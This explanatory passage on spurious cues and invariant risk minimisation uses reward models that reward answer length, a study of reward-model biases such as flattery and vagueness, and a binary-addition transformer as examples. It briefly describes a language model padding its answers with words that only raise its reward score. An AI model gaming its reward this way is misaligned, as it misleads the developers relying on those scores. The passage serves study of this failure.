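Answer length in *reward models* could be such a cue. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Its usual loss is the logistic loss of the difference between the two scores. If people prefer the longer answer in 60% of the pairs in every source, a model that uses only which answer is longer can lower its log loss from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. Length then satisfies IRM's constraint, because the same rule is optimal in every source.

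The shift comes later, when developers train a language model to get high scores. The language model can make all its answers longer than any in the original pairs. People may have preferred longer answers because they contained more information. If so, length is no longer a good sign once the language model adds words that only raise the score.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2025) tested for this kind of reliance with pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as length, use of lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models usually preferred the answer with more of the feature, and they often disagreed with human judges. This shows that the models relied on these features, but not that the features lowered the training loss.

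They also trained the models further on pairs built to contradict the cues. This reduced the bias and left the overall score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, about the same. Similarly, balancing the groups in Waterbirds left average accuracy unchanged.

Arithmetic gives a simpler example of a gap that comparing sources cannot reveal. Lopez-Paz describes a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that learns to add three-digit binary numbers with zero training loss but may fail on four digits. It may have memorised a table of sums, or learned a procedure that works only for the lengths it has seen. Both solutions have the same training loss as the correct rule, so the example does not show a wrong solution doing better in training. Testing on held-out three-digit sums might not distinguish them from the correct rule, but testing on a few four-digit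 sums would.
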